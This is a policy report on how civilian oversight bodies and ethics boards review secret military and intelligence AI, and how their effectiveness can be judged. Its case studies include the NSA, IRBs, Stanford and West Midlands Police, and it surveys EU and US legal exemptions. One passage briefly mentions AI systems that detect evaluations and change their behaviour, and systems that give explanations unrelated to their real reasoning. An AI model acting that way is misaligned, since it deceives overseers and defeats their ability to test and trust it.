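# Civilian oversight and ethics review boards for national security AI: how they are set up and how well they work

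## What oversight bodies and ethics boards do, and why secret AI is hard to oversee

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in secret, to sift intercepted messages, identify people and pick out targets for attack. Civilian oversight means scrutiny of that work by people outside the uniformed or operational chain, such as legislators, commissioners, inspectors and members of independent boards. Ethics boards judge projects or policies against stated principles. Some can block a project, while others, like the UK's defence ethics panel, only advise.

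The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) has allocated at least about $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016, according to *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That figure excludes secret programmes. The paper also cites reports that US forces used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran. Yet Congress and the public often cannot find out which types of system the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*.

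### Control, oversight, ethics and law

The word "oversight" is often used for four different activities, which can be illustrated with a tool that recommends targets to a commander. Civilian control is command of the forces by elected and appointed officials, such as a defence minister who orders the army to buy the tool or stop using it. Civilian oversight is scrutiny by people who do not command the forces, such as a parliamentary committee that asks how often the tool picked the wrong building. In legal review, lawyers assess whether a strike on a given target would break the law. In ethics review, a panel considers whether the conduct is right, which can remain in question after lawyers have found it legal. For example, a panel might think that no officer should approve forty targets in an hour, even if the law allows it.

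*Overseeing Intelligence Services* (2012), a toolkit for intelligence overseers edited by Born and Wills, draws the same line between control and oversight, but warns that some governments blur it and give overseers a few control duties as well. It also distinguishes legality from propriety, meaning moral justification. At that time, neither the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services nor the British Parliament's intelligence committee was responsible for judging propriety. The Dutch committee reviewed only legality, and British law limited the parliamentary committee to effectiveness and efficiency.

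### What counts as accountability

Officials use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it narrowly enough to test a real body against. He described it as a relation between an actor, such as an agency or an official, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

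Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include a minister's resignation, bad publicity, or a veto, as well as fines and prosecutions. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who exposes a failure may have no power to correct it, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the agency is merely sharing information.

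Much of what is called accountability fails this test. Publishing a policy is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Asking experts for their views before a decision is consultation. An ethics panel whose advice a ministry is free to reject therefore holds nobody to account, however good the advice, unless the ministry must later explain to someone how it responded.

Dubnick (2014) finds this account too narrow, because people also answer to one another in informal settings and everyday dealings. That is plausible inside a secret agency, where arguments between colleagues may stop more bad ideas than any committee does. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* covers accountability both as a virtue, meaning a quality that good officials have, and as a mechanism. Outsiders can check whether a mechanism exists, but they cannot judge the virtue of people they cannot meet.

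How much an oversight body can do depends first on its mandate, which is the set of agencies, systems and questions the law allows it to examine. It also depends on the body's access in practice to things such as classified files, the AI model, logs, staff and contractors. Independence means that the agency under review does not control the overseers' appointment, pay, staff or dismissal. Powers vary widely. Some bodies can only advise, some can inspect, and some must give approval before an agency can go ahead. A few can force witnesses to appear or order an agency to stop.

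Born and Wills say an oversight body needs, at minimum, the power to get information, question officials and issue findings. Scheinin (2010), in *Compilation of good practices on legal and institutional frameworks and measures*, a UN report drawn from the laws of many states, describes a fuller set of practices, which includes at least one civilian institution independent of both the intelligence services and the executive. Overseers can open their own investigations and have unhindered access to information, officials and premises, and bodies that handle complaints can issue binding orders. Very few states had adopted all of these practices.

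The timing of a review also affects what it can achieve. Prior approval can prevent harm, but reviewers have only forecasts and test results to go on. Inspecting a system already in use gives them facts, though sometimes only after a disaster. Software blurs the line between the two stages because a supplier can change a model after approval, in effect creating a new system that nobody has reviewed.

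### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who was deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council in 2021–22, explains why AI strains these arrangements. She summarizes her argument in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and gives it in full in a 2025 book with the same title.

*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports on a lecture by Deeks, whose argument starts from secrecy. Agencies have to hide their sources and technology from adversaries, which means hiding them from their own public too. Legislators then rely on the executive for information, and courts must wait for someone to bring a case. Even officials inside government see only their own work. For example, a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets will know nothing of a counterterrorism operation down the hall.

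A neural network turns data into a recommendation through a great many numerical settings, and no single setting explains the result. Even its designers may be unable to tell why it marked one lorry and ignored another. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes a range of AI systems, from those an expert can read to those that even experts cannot, and notes that governments widely deploy the opaque ones because they handle unstructured material better. A tool that analyses drone video is at the opaque end. Opacity has practical as well as moral consequences. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts unpredictability and lost trust among the operational risks.

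In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks argues that the usual checks weaken together when a secret programme uses an opaque model. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a contractor trained it, so they may not know whether the data was collected unlawfully. Members of Congress with access to a classified programme have trouble understanding the technology. Senior officials often do too, and the staff of a national commission on AI met many who freely admitted that they did not grasp the basic concepts. Courts rarely hear such cases, and they defer to the executive when they do.

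Using AI in secret operations makes blame harder to assign. After a drone strike, classification may already hide whether the military or the CIA fired. If an algorithm made an error, responsibility must also be traced among its developers, data suppliers and users. Deeks calls this combination "double unaccountability".

Power also shifts from lawyers to engineers, who settle legal questions while writing code, sometimes without noticing. Deeks cites an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups with different instructions, to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. Although a speed limit is much less vague than the law of armed conflict, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers.

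Secrecy and the opacity of AI systems compound each other, because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. The usual remedy for secrecy is to let a few trusted people with clearance examine the program, but a few generalists can understand little of how a neural network works. Understanding an opaque system normally takes many outside experts, and classification keeps them out.

### Does AI change anything?

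One objection is that engineers can open the inner box by building AI systems that give reasons for their decisions. Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a personal blog post, made this objection after a lecture by Deeks in Australia. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who now also works at the AI company Anthropic, raised the same possibility in a podcast interview, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025). Deeks accepted that better explanations would help, but she understood that they tend to reduce performance. She added that a system can produce a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Rozenshtein said that people do this too. Deeks agreed, but replied that Congress can call a cabinet secretary back and keep asking questions.

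At a September 2025 panel, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, is different in kind from the sensitive and confidential techniques that intelligence agencies already use (Virginia Law Weekly, *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*). Agencies have run complicated secret technology under supervision for decades, which raises the question of how well that supervision worked.

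One documented test of oversight involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, let the agency collect telephone records in bulk. Analysts could search the archive only with numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to specified terrorism targets. The agency also compared incoming records with an "alert list" and assured the court that every number on it met this standard. The agency's director conceded in a declaration filed by the US government (2009) that this was wrong. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list on 15 January 2009, about 11 per cent, had approval.

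The director denied that anyone had meant to mislead. Staff had taken the court's phrase "archived data" to exclude records that were still arriving, and the judges then received an inaccurate description in report after report. The Desk's *NSA officials didn't know how phone collection program worked* (2014) quotes the government's filing, which said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The NSA's review attributed the problem to a lack of shared understanding among its operational, technical, legal and oversight staff. Judge Walton was harsher, writing in an order described in Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV* that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". Analysts would now need the court's permission case by case unless a life was in immediate danger.

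This supports Lederman up to a point. A court was misled for more than two years about an ordinary matching list that, as far as the filings show, used no machine learning. The case is also poor evidence that agencies can already manage such technology, since the court acted only after the government reported its own mistake. AI probably does make the repair harder. Once the right people looked, they could count the unapproved numbers and install software to block them, though earlier fixes for related violations had failed twice. Nobody can go through a neural network and delete the faulty rule in the same way, but testers can still measure how often the network errs.

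Overseers still have options when an AI system is secret or opaque. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes commercial secrecy, which a company chooses and a legislature can end by requiring disclosure or audits, from the harder case of a system that detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) favours checks on process that work even while a model stays opaque, such as incident reports and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

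Deeks's proposals mostly follow this indirect route. She wants Congress to borrow from the law on covert action, so that the president would have to sign off on very high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress of them. Officials who expect to be asked why a system chose a target would have a reason to demand systems whose choices can be explained. Congress could also cut off funding until accuracy improved. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a largely admiring review, Patel (2025) found a gap in the notification proposal. Notification rules are written for distinct events, such as an operation or a deployment of troops, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. Somebody would have to define which of its outputs count as an event.

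### One tool, from laboratory to strike

Suppose an army wants software that analyzes drone video and intercepted signals and produces a ranked list of targets for a commander. This tool is hypothetical, but the Pentagon's Maven Smart System does similar work.

An AI system for analyzing footage begins as a research project, in which engineers train a model on old footage and decide what it should flag. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory knows about it. The ministry may ask an ethics panel for advice, and a lawyer may attend if invited. Deeks would like lawyers to be involved before development starts, but in her interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues she doubted that this happens, especially because agencies buy so many tools from companies. That is unfortunate, because a system is easiest to change at this stage.

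A company then wins the contract for the full version. Legislators approve the money, perhaps under a budget heading too broad to reveal the tool. Procurement officials write the contract terms, which bind everyone who comes later. If those terms don't give the army the right to examine the model or its training data, the army may have nothing to hand over when an inspector asks.

The next group, the testers, run the software on images whose contents they already know. They do not need to understand the model, but they need realistic test conditions. In 2024 Maven's algorithms could reportedly recognise a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow, so a team that tested only in good weather would have reported twice the accuracy that soldiers got in snow. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of this testing.

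Someone senior now has to approve the tool for use. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior leaders review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But this tool only makes recommendations and a person fires the weapon, so those leaders may never review it. The managers who commissioned the tool could end up making the decision, with whatever advice a lawyer or a responsible AI office can give.

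At headquarters, the group involved narrows to a few analysts, the commander and perhaps a legal adviser, all short of time. Media investigations found that Israeli forces in Gaza did too little to corroborate targets recommended by AI, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. When the company updates the system, the army ends up using an untested version unless someone repeats the tests.

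Then a strike hits a family home that the tool had ranked as a weapons store. Many people may finally look into it, including military investigators, an inspector general (a watchdog inside a US department who reports to its head and to Congress), a legislative committee, journalists, and occasionally a court. They will want to know what the commander saw, which version of the model produced it, and how long anyone spent checking it. If the army kept no logs, they may never find out.

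They must also decide whom to question, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One person labelled the footage, another ran the tests and a third approved the update. A forum could hold responsible the organisation, its head, all its members, or each individual according to their part. Individual blame is the fairest in principle, but here it would probably fall on the commander, who handled the list last and may have known little about how the software made it compared with the others. A forum that holds the army as a whole responsible can demand answers and redress without first tracing the error through the model and the contractors.

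## How to tell whether an oversight body works

There is usually plenty of evidence that a board met, but very little about what would have happened without it. The evidence comes at three levels, which official reports often conflate. Activity is what the body does, such as meeting, inspecting and publishing reports. Response is what the agency does as a result, such as accepting a recommendation, retraining a model or cancelling a project. Outcome is the effect on the people the body exists to protect, such as fewer unlawful searches or fewer strikes on the wrong building. A body can pass Bovens's test of accountability, which covers questions, judgements and consequences, without reducing the error rate.

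Minutes are enough to prove that a board was active. To prove a response to its advice, someone has to compare the system before and after the advice and find out why it changed, since engineers also change systems for other reasons. Suppose a board tells an army to test its targeting tool in snow. A letter accepting the advice is weak evidence of a response. A report of tests in snow is better, and an order that keeps officers from relying on the tool in weather where it did badly is better still. Outcomes are even harder to prove, because that requires a count of errors in real use, made by someone with a reason to look for them, and an estimate of how many there would have been without the advice.

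### The missing comparison

The main difficulty is estimating how many bad strikes a board prevented, which would require seeing the same army fight the same war without the board. Comparing the army before and after it set up the board does not isolate the board's effect, because the war and the software will have changed too. Comparing it with another army is not much better. Some governments create boards because they care about the problem and others because of a scandal, and either the concern or the scandal could affect the error rate on its own.

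A ministry could in principle test the board by drawing lots to decide which projects it reviews, if the ministry were willing to let the others go ahead unreviewed. It would need a great many projects because serious harm is rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of unreviewed projects end in a serious incident and that review halves the figure. With 40 projects in each group, the ministry should expect 0.8 incidents without review and 0.4 with it, and would most likely see none or one in each group. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would need about 2,300 projects per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

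Error counts can also mislead, because an overseer who looks harder finds more. The judges supervising the NSA's telephone records program knew of no problem with the alert list for more than two years because nobody had told them. A rise in recorded violations may therefore mean that inspection has improved.

Secrecy can make a board look worse or better than it is. Outsiders may underrate a good board because the projects it stopped in secret leave no public trace, while failures sometimes leak. Official summaries tend to make a board look more effective than it is when the agency under review chooses what to declassify. The agency may also decide for itself whether it has carried out a recommendation. An army that has promised to improve its testing can write a new testing policy, mark the recommendation as implemented and go on testing as before.

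### Forty approvals out of forty

A low refusal rate is especially hard to interpret, because a board may change which projects are submitted to it. Suppose the ethics boards at two ministries each reviewed 40 AI projects last year and approved them all. At the first ministry, board members get a two-page summary the day before each meeting, ask a question about privacy and approve the project. At the second, engineers began the year with 55 ideas. They dropped 15 because they expected the board to refuse them, including a tool that would have guessed people's loyalties from where they prayed, and rewrote another 20 before submitting them. The two boards could publish identical annual reports, even though only 73 per cent of the second ministry's original ideas went ahead.

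An auditor could tell the two ministries apart using records that begin before the formal review. The auditor would want a register that lists each idea from when a team first asks for money or data, with the reason for any withdrawal written down at the time. Successive drafts and any informal advice from the board's staff would also help. In the second ministry, these papers would show engineers citing the board when they dropped or changed their plans.

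An auditor would still need to read the papers carefully. An engineer may blame the board for ending a project that had run out of money. Frightened teams may drop good ideas along with bad ones, a harm of deterrence that is easy to miss. Other teams may avoid review of their worst ideas by calling them something other than AI, and an auditor would catch that only by comparing the board's list with an inventory of the software in use.

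A more direct test is to send both boards a fake proposal with a serious flaw in it. The board that signs everything will presumably sign that too. (It might still deter people for a while, until they noticed.)

### Fifty years of medical ethics boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and reviewed the Pentagon's AI work in 2026, tested three commercial medical ethics boards by asking them to approve human trials of a fictitious device. One board approved the plan. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts that after GAO reported this in 2009, the board agreed to stop taking on new studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it later closed. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but the test found one that was not doing its job, without needing a comparison group.

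Institutional review boards, or IRBs, are much older than any board for AI. Congress required them in 1974 for health department-funded research on people, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for nearly thirty years. Researchers generally cannot start work until an IRB approves it, and the UK's defence ethics panel has no such power to hold up work.

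Almost half a century later, GAO found that the two federal regulators had never assessed how well IRBs protect research subjects. The regulators check whether boards follow the rules, but they inspect only a small share of the about 2,300 boards in the United States. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven. Officials at that office said their recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but GAO thought it was unclear whether this was only because they had done so few.

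The regulators had some excuse, because nobody has a validated measure of how well a board protects people, and a board's contribution is hard to separate from that of the sponsor, the hospital and the researchers. Experts have suggested substitutes, including mock proposals, audits of meetings by members of other boards, and surveys of whether research participants feel protected, but few people have tried these or studied them much.

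Academic research has produced little evidence on whether ethics boards work. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) screened more than 4,200 titles and kept 198 empirical studies of research ethics review. It found no controlled trials. About three-quarters of the 198 studies examined administrative processes, and only seven studied the participants, the people the boards exist to protect. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined those terms in a way that others could measure. The search ended in 2014, but *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (2023) still found little or no published data on the outcomes of reviews.

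Regulators and accreditors mostly measure paperwork and training. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) argued in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that audits and accreditation can improve a committee's procedures but leave many of the critical questions unanswered, because they look at structure and process. SACHRP (2023), the health department's advisory committee on research protection, recommended more inspections and training while conceding that these are proxies for effectiveness. Such proxies can be poor measures of it. Federal rules require IRBs to weigh a trial's scientific merit against its risks, yet *Flying Blind* (2024) cites interviews in which members admitted ignoring this duty or said they did not feel qualified for it.

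None of this proves that IRBs are useless. *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to believe that the boards protect people and important reasons to question it.

GAO's own follow-up shows how a recommendation can be counted as implemented after discussion alone. In 2023 it recommended that the health department convene stakeholders to examine ways of measuring IRB effectiveness, and put them into practice "as appropriate". The department sought advice and held meetings, including one in October 2024 at which experts discussed four approaches, but it adopted no new approach. GAO nevertheless closed the recommendation as implemented because it judged that the department had met its intent. The phrase "as appropriate" allowed for that, but a count of closed recommendations would still include this one as a success. An agency grading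 itself would have more reason to be generous than GAO, an outside auditor with no stake in the health department's reputation.

The mock proposal is the most useful idea to borrow for secret AI. A tester with clearance could write one, and the board could publish its own score without revealing any real system. Surveys of the people affected would rarely be possible, because people under secret surveillance do not know about it. If IRB regulators never measured outcomes, despite having thousands of boards and mostly unclassified research to study, a secret board's lack of outcome data is weak evidence that it has failed and no evidence that it has succeeded.

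### Stanford's condition on research money

Institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States look at risks to study participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results. Most AI research therefore falls outside their review. In 2020 Stanford University created an Ethics and Society Review for an internal AI research fund to fill this gap. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The fund released no money until a panel of professors had finished reviewing the proposal. The panel could recommend refusal, but the fund made the final decision.

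The panel supported all 41 proposals it saw in its first year, so it is a real case of the puzzle about the two ministries. In this case, the working papers survive. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include the people who built the scheme, reports that the panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones for more work. On 26 of the small ones, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects.

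Some of the resulting promises were weak. One team proposed technology to sense stress in people at work and recognised that oppressive employers might use it for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. After a discussion, the team wrote back about protecting its data, but did not address what would happen once somebody sold the product. The team finally promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although an oppressive employer could ignore the explanation.

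The evaluation relied on researchers' own accounts after the review. Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design. The figure is rough because so few people answered. *Ethics and Society Review*, the journal version of the study (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change. One team was considering rebuilding its research question around privacy. Those four people's answers are better evidence than the survey figure, because an outsider could check a named change against the project's files.

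The study had no control group and no earlier measure of the researchers' habits. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a few people applied to the fund because of the ethics review, so the sample may have favoured people who already supported such reviews. One interview does give an example of deterrence. An engineer described spending two hours with colleagues, before any panellist had read their work, thinking of bad uses for their technology because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel.

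By November 2024 the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university institute whose fund it began with. The institute also reported which risks came up most often, including bias, which came up in 80 per cent of its projects. These figures measure the scheme's activity but do not show whether the researchers kept their promises or whether the reviews reduced harm.

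A defence ministry could easily copy Stanford's use of funding, since it also pays for research and can withhold money while a design is still easy to change. Later advice can come too late, as it did for one Stanford researcher who got useful suggestions about data collection after collecting the data. The panel would be harder to copy, because Stanford drew its members from nine departments, and few professors of anthropology or history hold a security clearance. The panel would also face a different question. One Stanford team working on satellite images treated surveillance by the armed forces and intelligence agencies of authoritarian states as the misuse to guard against. A military board must judge surveillance as the intended use, so it cannot accept a promise to stick to civilian work as a safeguard.

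### A police force's critical friends

Police work resembles intelligence work in that both involve deciding whom to watch. In 2019, West Midlands Police in England and the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up a committee to advise on tools built by the force's data laboratory. The committee's members include academics, police and lay people. They can recommend rejecting a project, but the chief constable decides. The commissioner's office publishes most of the committee's papers and minutes.

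*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with ten committee members, six people from the police and the laboratory, and ten community representatives, as well as the minutes and a look at two of the tools. Marion Oswald chairs the committee and had already written about it as an insider in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022). Other members of the team carried out the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*. This reduces the risk that her role biased the results, but findings that the documents support still deserve more weight.

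The clearest case of developers responding to the committee involved a model meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers told the committee that the model was right 54 per cent of the time, and the committee repeatedly said this was not good enough. An error was then found in the code, and the true figure was much lower. The developers shelved the project, partly because of the committee. As far as the interviews show, the committee did not find the error, and it had objected to the model based on the inflated figure.

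The committee also worried about a second model, which predicts which offenders will go on to commit seriously harmful crimes. Developers had given it stop-and-search records, including searches in which officers found nothing. Such records can reflect whom officers choose to stop as much as who commits crime. The briefing papers confirm that the laboratory removed the searches that found nothing, so this example does not depend on anyone's memory.

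In later tests of that model, covering September 2021 to April 2022, its accuracy was 92 per cent but its precision was only 38 per cent, meaning that of every 100 people it flagged as likely to turn to high-harm crime, 38 did. Accuracy can be high despite low precision because most offenders never turn to high-harm crime, and the model is counted as correct each time it predicts that they won't. Precision had fallen since the first tests. The committee received the evaluation in November 2022, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in the minutes of that meeting or later ones. The minutes may not record everything said, and staff reportedly made little use of the forecasts. Even so, a committee of experts may have overlooked the figure that mattered most to the people flagged, despite having the evaluation.

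The committee's minutes did not record all of its influence. A member of the laboratory described warning colleagues that the laboratory would not put certain proposals to the committee as they had worded them. This is the deterrence described in the second imaginary ministry, and it came to light only because a researcher asked. A police interviewee complained that finished tools were sitting unused while staff waited for permission from the committee, which has no power to grant it. An advisory body can evidently acquire something like a veto if people act as though they need its approval.

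Little is known about what happens once a tool is in use. Interviewees were concerned that projects did not come back to the committee after going live, and no public document systematically records whether the force took the committee's advice. One member hoped that the work was more than "tick-box compliance" but could not see whether it was. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) makes the general case for reviewing projects afterwards, because researchers can come to treat advance approval as a hurdle to clear and then forget. The West Midlands study offers good evidence that the force responded to the committee, but none on whether the police wrongly suspected fewer people.

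The West Midlands study's method would work in an intelligence agency. Cleared researchers could interview both sides, compare the minutes with the technical files and publish how many projects changed or stopped. They would need stronger rights of access than the West Midlands team had, because confidentiality kept that team from seeing one of the live tools even though the police force supported the study. An agency would find it much harder to publish its minutes, which in the West Midlands let outsiders notice that precision went unmentioned.

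### Questions to ask of any oversight body

For secret AI, then, most of the available evidence will concern response, and its value depends on who collected it. The following questions apply to advisers, inspectors and courts alike:

- Which systems may the body examine, and does it see the model, test results and logs or only a briefing?
- When does it see a system, and does the system come back after an update or a period of use?
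- What can it forbid or punish, and who can overrule it?
- Who appoints its members, pays for its staff and can dismiss them?
- Which projects has it changed or stopped, according to someone other than the agency or the body itself?
- How many proposals did people drop or rewrite before review? This matters most for bodies with a power of approval, such as the FBI's AI Ethics Council.
- Who decides that the agency has carried out a recommendation, and on what proof?
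- Does anyone count errors and unlawful uses once a system is running, and how hard do they look?

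## Which national security AI oversight bodies may examine

Lawmakers can define an oversight body's mandate by agency, purpose or type of system. The Dutch review committee oversees the country's two intelligence services, so it can examine any software they run, but not the same software in an infantry headquarters. The European Union's AI Act defines its scope by purpose, and covers a face-recognition program when the police use it but not when an army does. American rules on government AI apply according to the type of computer system. Each method leaves some AI outside review, and the agency under review usually decides first whether a new tool is covered.

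An exemption from an AI law does not remove an oversight body's existing powers. The Dutch committee's own statute still allows it to inspect an intelligence service's AI. But the committee would have to judge the system by general privacy and surveillance law, because the AI Act's requirements to test high-risk systems, keep logs and arrange human supervision would not apply to the service.

### Europe's two exemptions

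Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. It also exempts any AI system to the extent that it is marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The exemption extends to a system kept off the EU market if its output is used in the EU only for those purposes, as when an ally abroad runs the software and sends over the results.

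The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers mixed cases. A company that sells one face-recognition product to both armies and police forces must meet the Act's requirements for it, although the armies' use remains exempt. If an army lends a purely military system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to the police's use.

The Act covers law enforcement and public security but does not define national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Police also fight terrorism, so a counterterrorism unit that wants to scan faces in a railway station has a reason to call the work national security.

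The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. Under the same article, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A government may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services. If it chooses not to, the condition adds little, because human rights treaties already bind the state and the convention's requirement for independent national oversight would not cover the exempt work.

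### What the American exemption covers

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for AI in the US government. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to test and monitor risky systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced it in 2025. Both memoranda exclude AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System".

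Federal law defines a national security system as an information system, run by an agency or its contractor, that involves intelligence, secret codes, the command of military forces or equipment integral to a weapon. The definition also covers other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll and logistics, and any system protected at all times by procedures for classified information. The exemption from OMB's rules depends on how software is used, so the same language model is covered when it drafts press releases for the Army but exempt when it summarises intercepted calls.

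Even the Pentagon's ordinary AI systems, such as the press-release tool, may stay out of public view. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list their specific uses of AI, but exempts all of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and national security systems elsewhere. The Pentagon must still report to OMB any waiver of the risk rules for its ordinary systems, and publish a summary. The public could therefore learn that the Pentagon had waived a rule for one personnel system, but not be able to look up its other personnel systems.

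### The rules of October 2024

President Biden tried to fill the gap with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which ordered a counterpart to OMB's rules. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) is that counterpart.

The framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimate. Some of the bans repeated existing law, such as the one on "unlawfully"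 disadvantaging people because of their race or sex, while others went beyond it. The ban on inferring religion or politics from biometrics resembles one in the AI Act, from which European intelligence services are exempt.

The category below banned uses was "high-impact" AI, whose output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety, among other things. Agencies had to presume certain uses were high-impact, including identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about them.

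The hypothetical targeting tool shows how much discretion this left. Its list leads to air strikes, so it clearly poses a risk to safety. But the army could argue that the commander's judgement is the basis for each strike, and that the tool ranks buildings instead of suspects. The framework's wording, "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", weakens the first argument, but the army itself would decide whether that argument holds. The framework left AI in weapons to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which may not cover the tool either.

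For a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. A reviewer not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it, "to the extent practicable". That reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

The chief AI officer promoted AI inside the agency, removed barriers to it and normally chaired the governance board of senior officials that managed its risks. The same officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year and renew the waiver after that. Each waiver needed a written justification, for example that the practice would unacceptably impede critical operations, and the officer had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not waive the nine bans.

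Agencies also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. Nearly everyone involved worked for the executive. Outside oversight relied mainly on the agencies' privacy and civil liberties officers, who had to include every waiver in reports they already made under a 2007 law. Those reports go to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence also had to publish the number of waivers each year, which would at least have let the public notice a sudden rise.

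The rules had little time to work. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices. By then a new president had been in office for three months. The framework lasted about thirteen months after that deadline.

### What NSPM-11 revoked and kept

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces NSM-25 and rescinds it along with "associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the framework, but the obvious reading is that "associated guidance" includes it. It is less clear whether the memorandum also cancels the rules each department wrote to apply the framework, because another clause directs departments to update their policies after new guidance appears. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates.

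NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban covers only what was already forbidden, so it depends on somebody finding the surveillance unlawful. The memorandum has no rule against inferring religion from a face, no rule about nuclear weapons and no category of high-impact uses, and it does not require inventories or governance boards.

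Some of the older approach survives. Agencies must still test and validate their systems and be able to monitor and correct them in use. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change because both presidents made the human chain of command responsible for AI. He is less sure that anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy.

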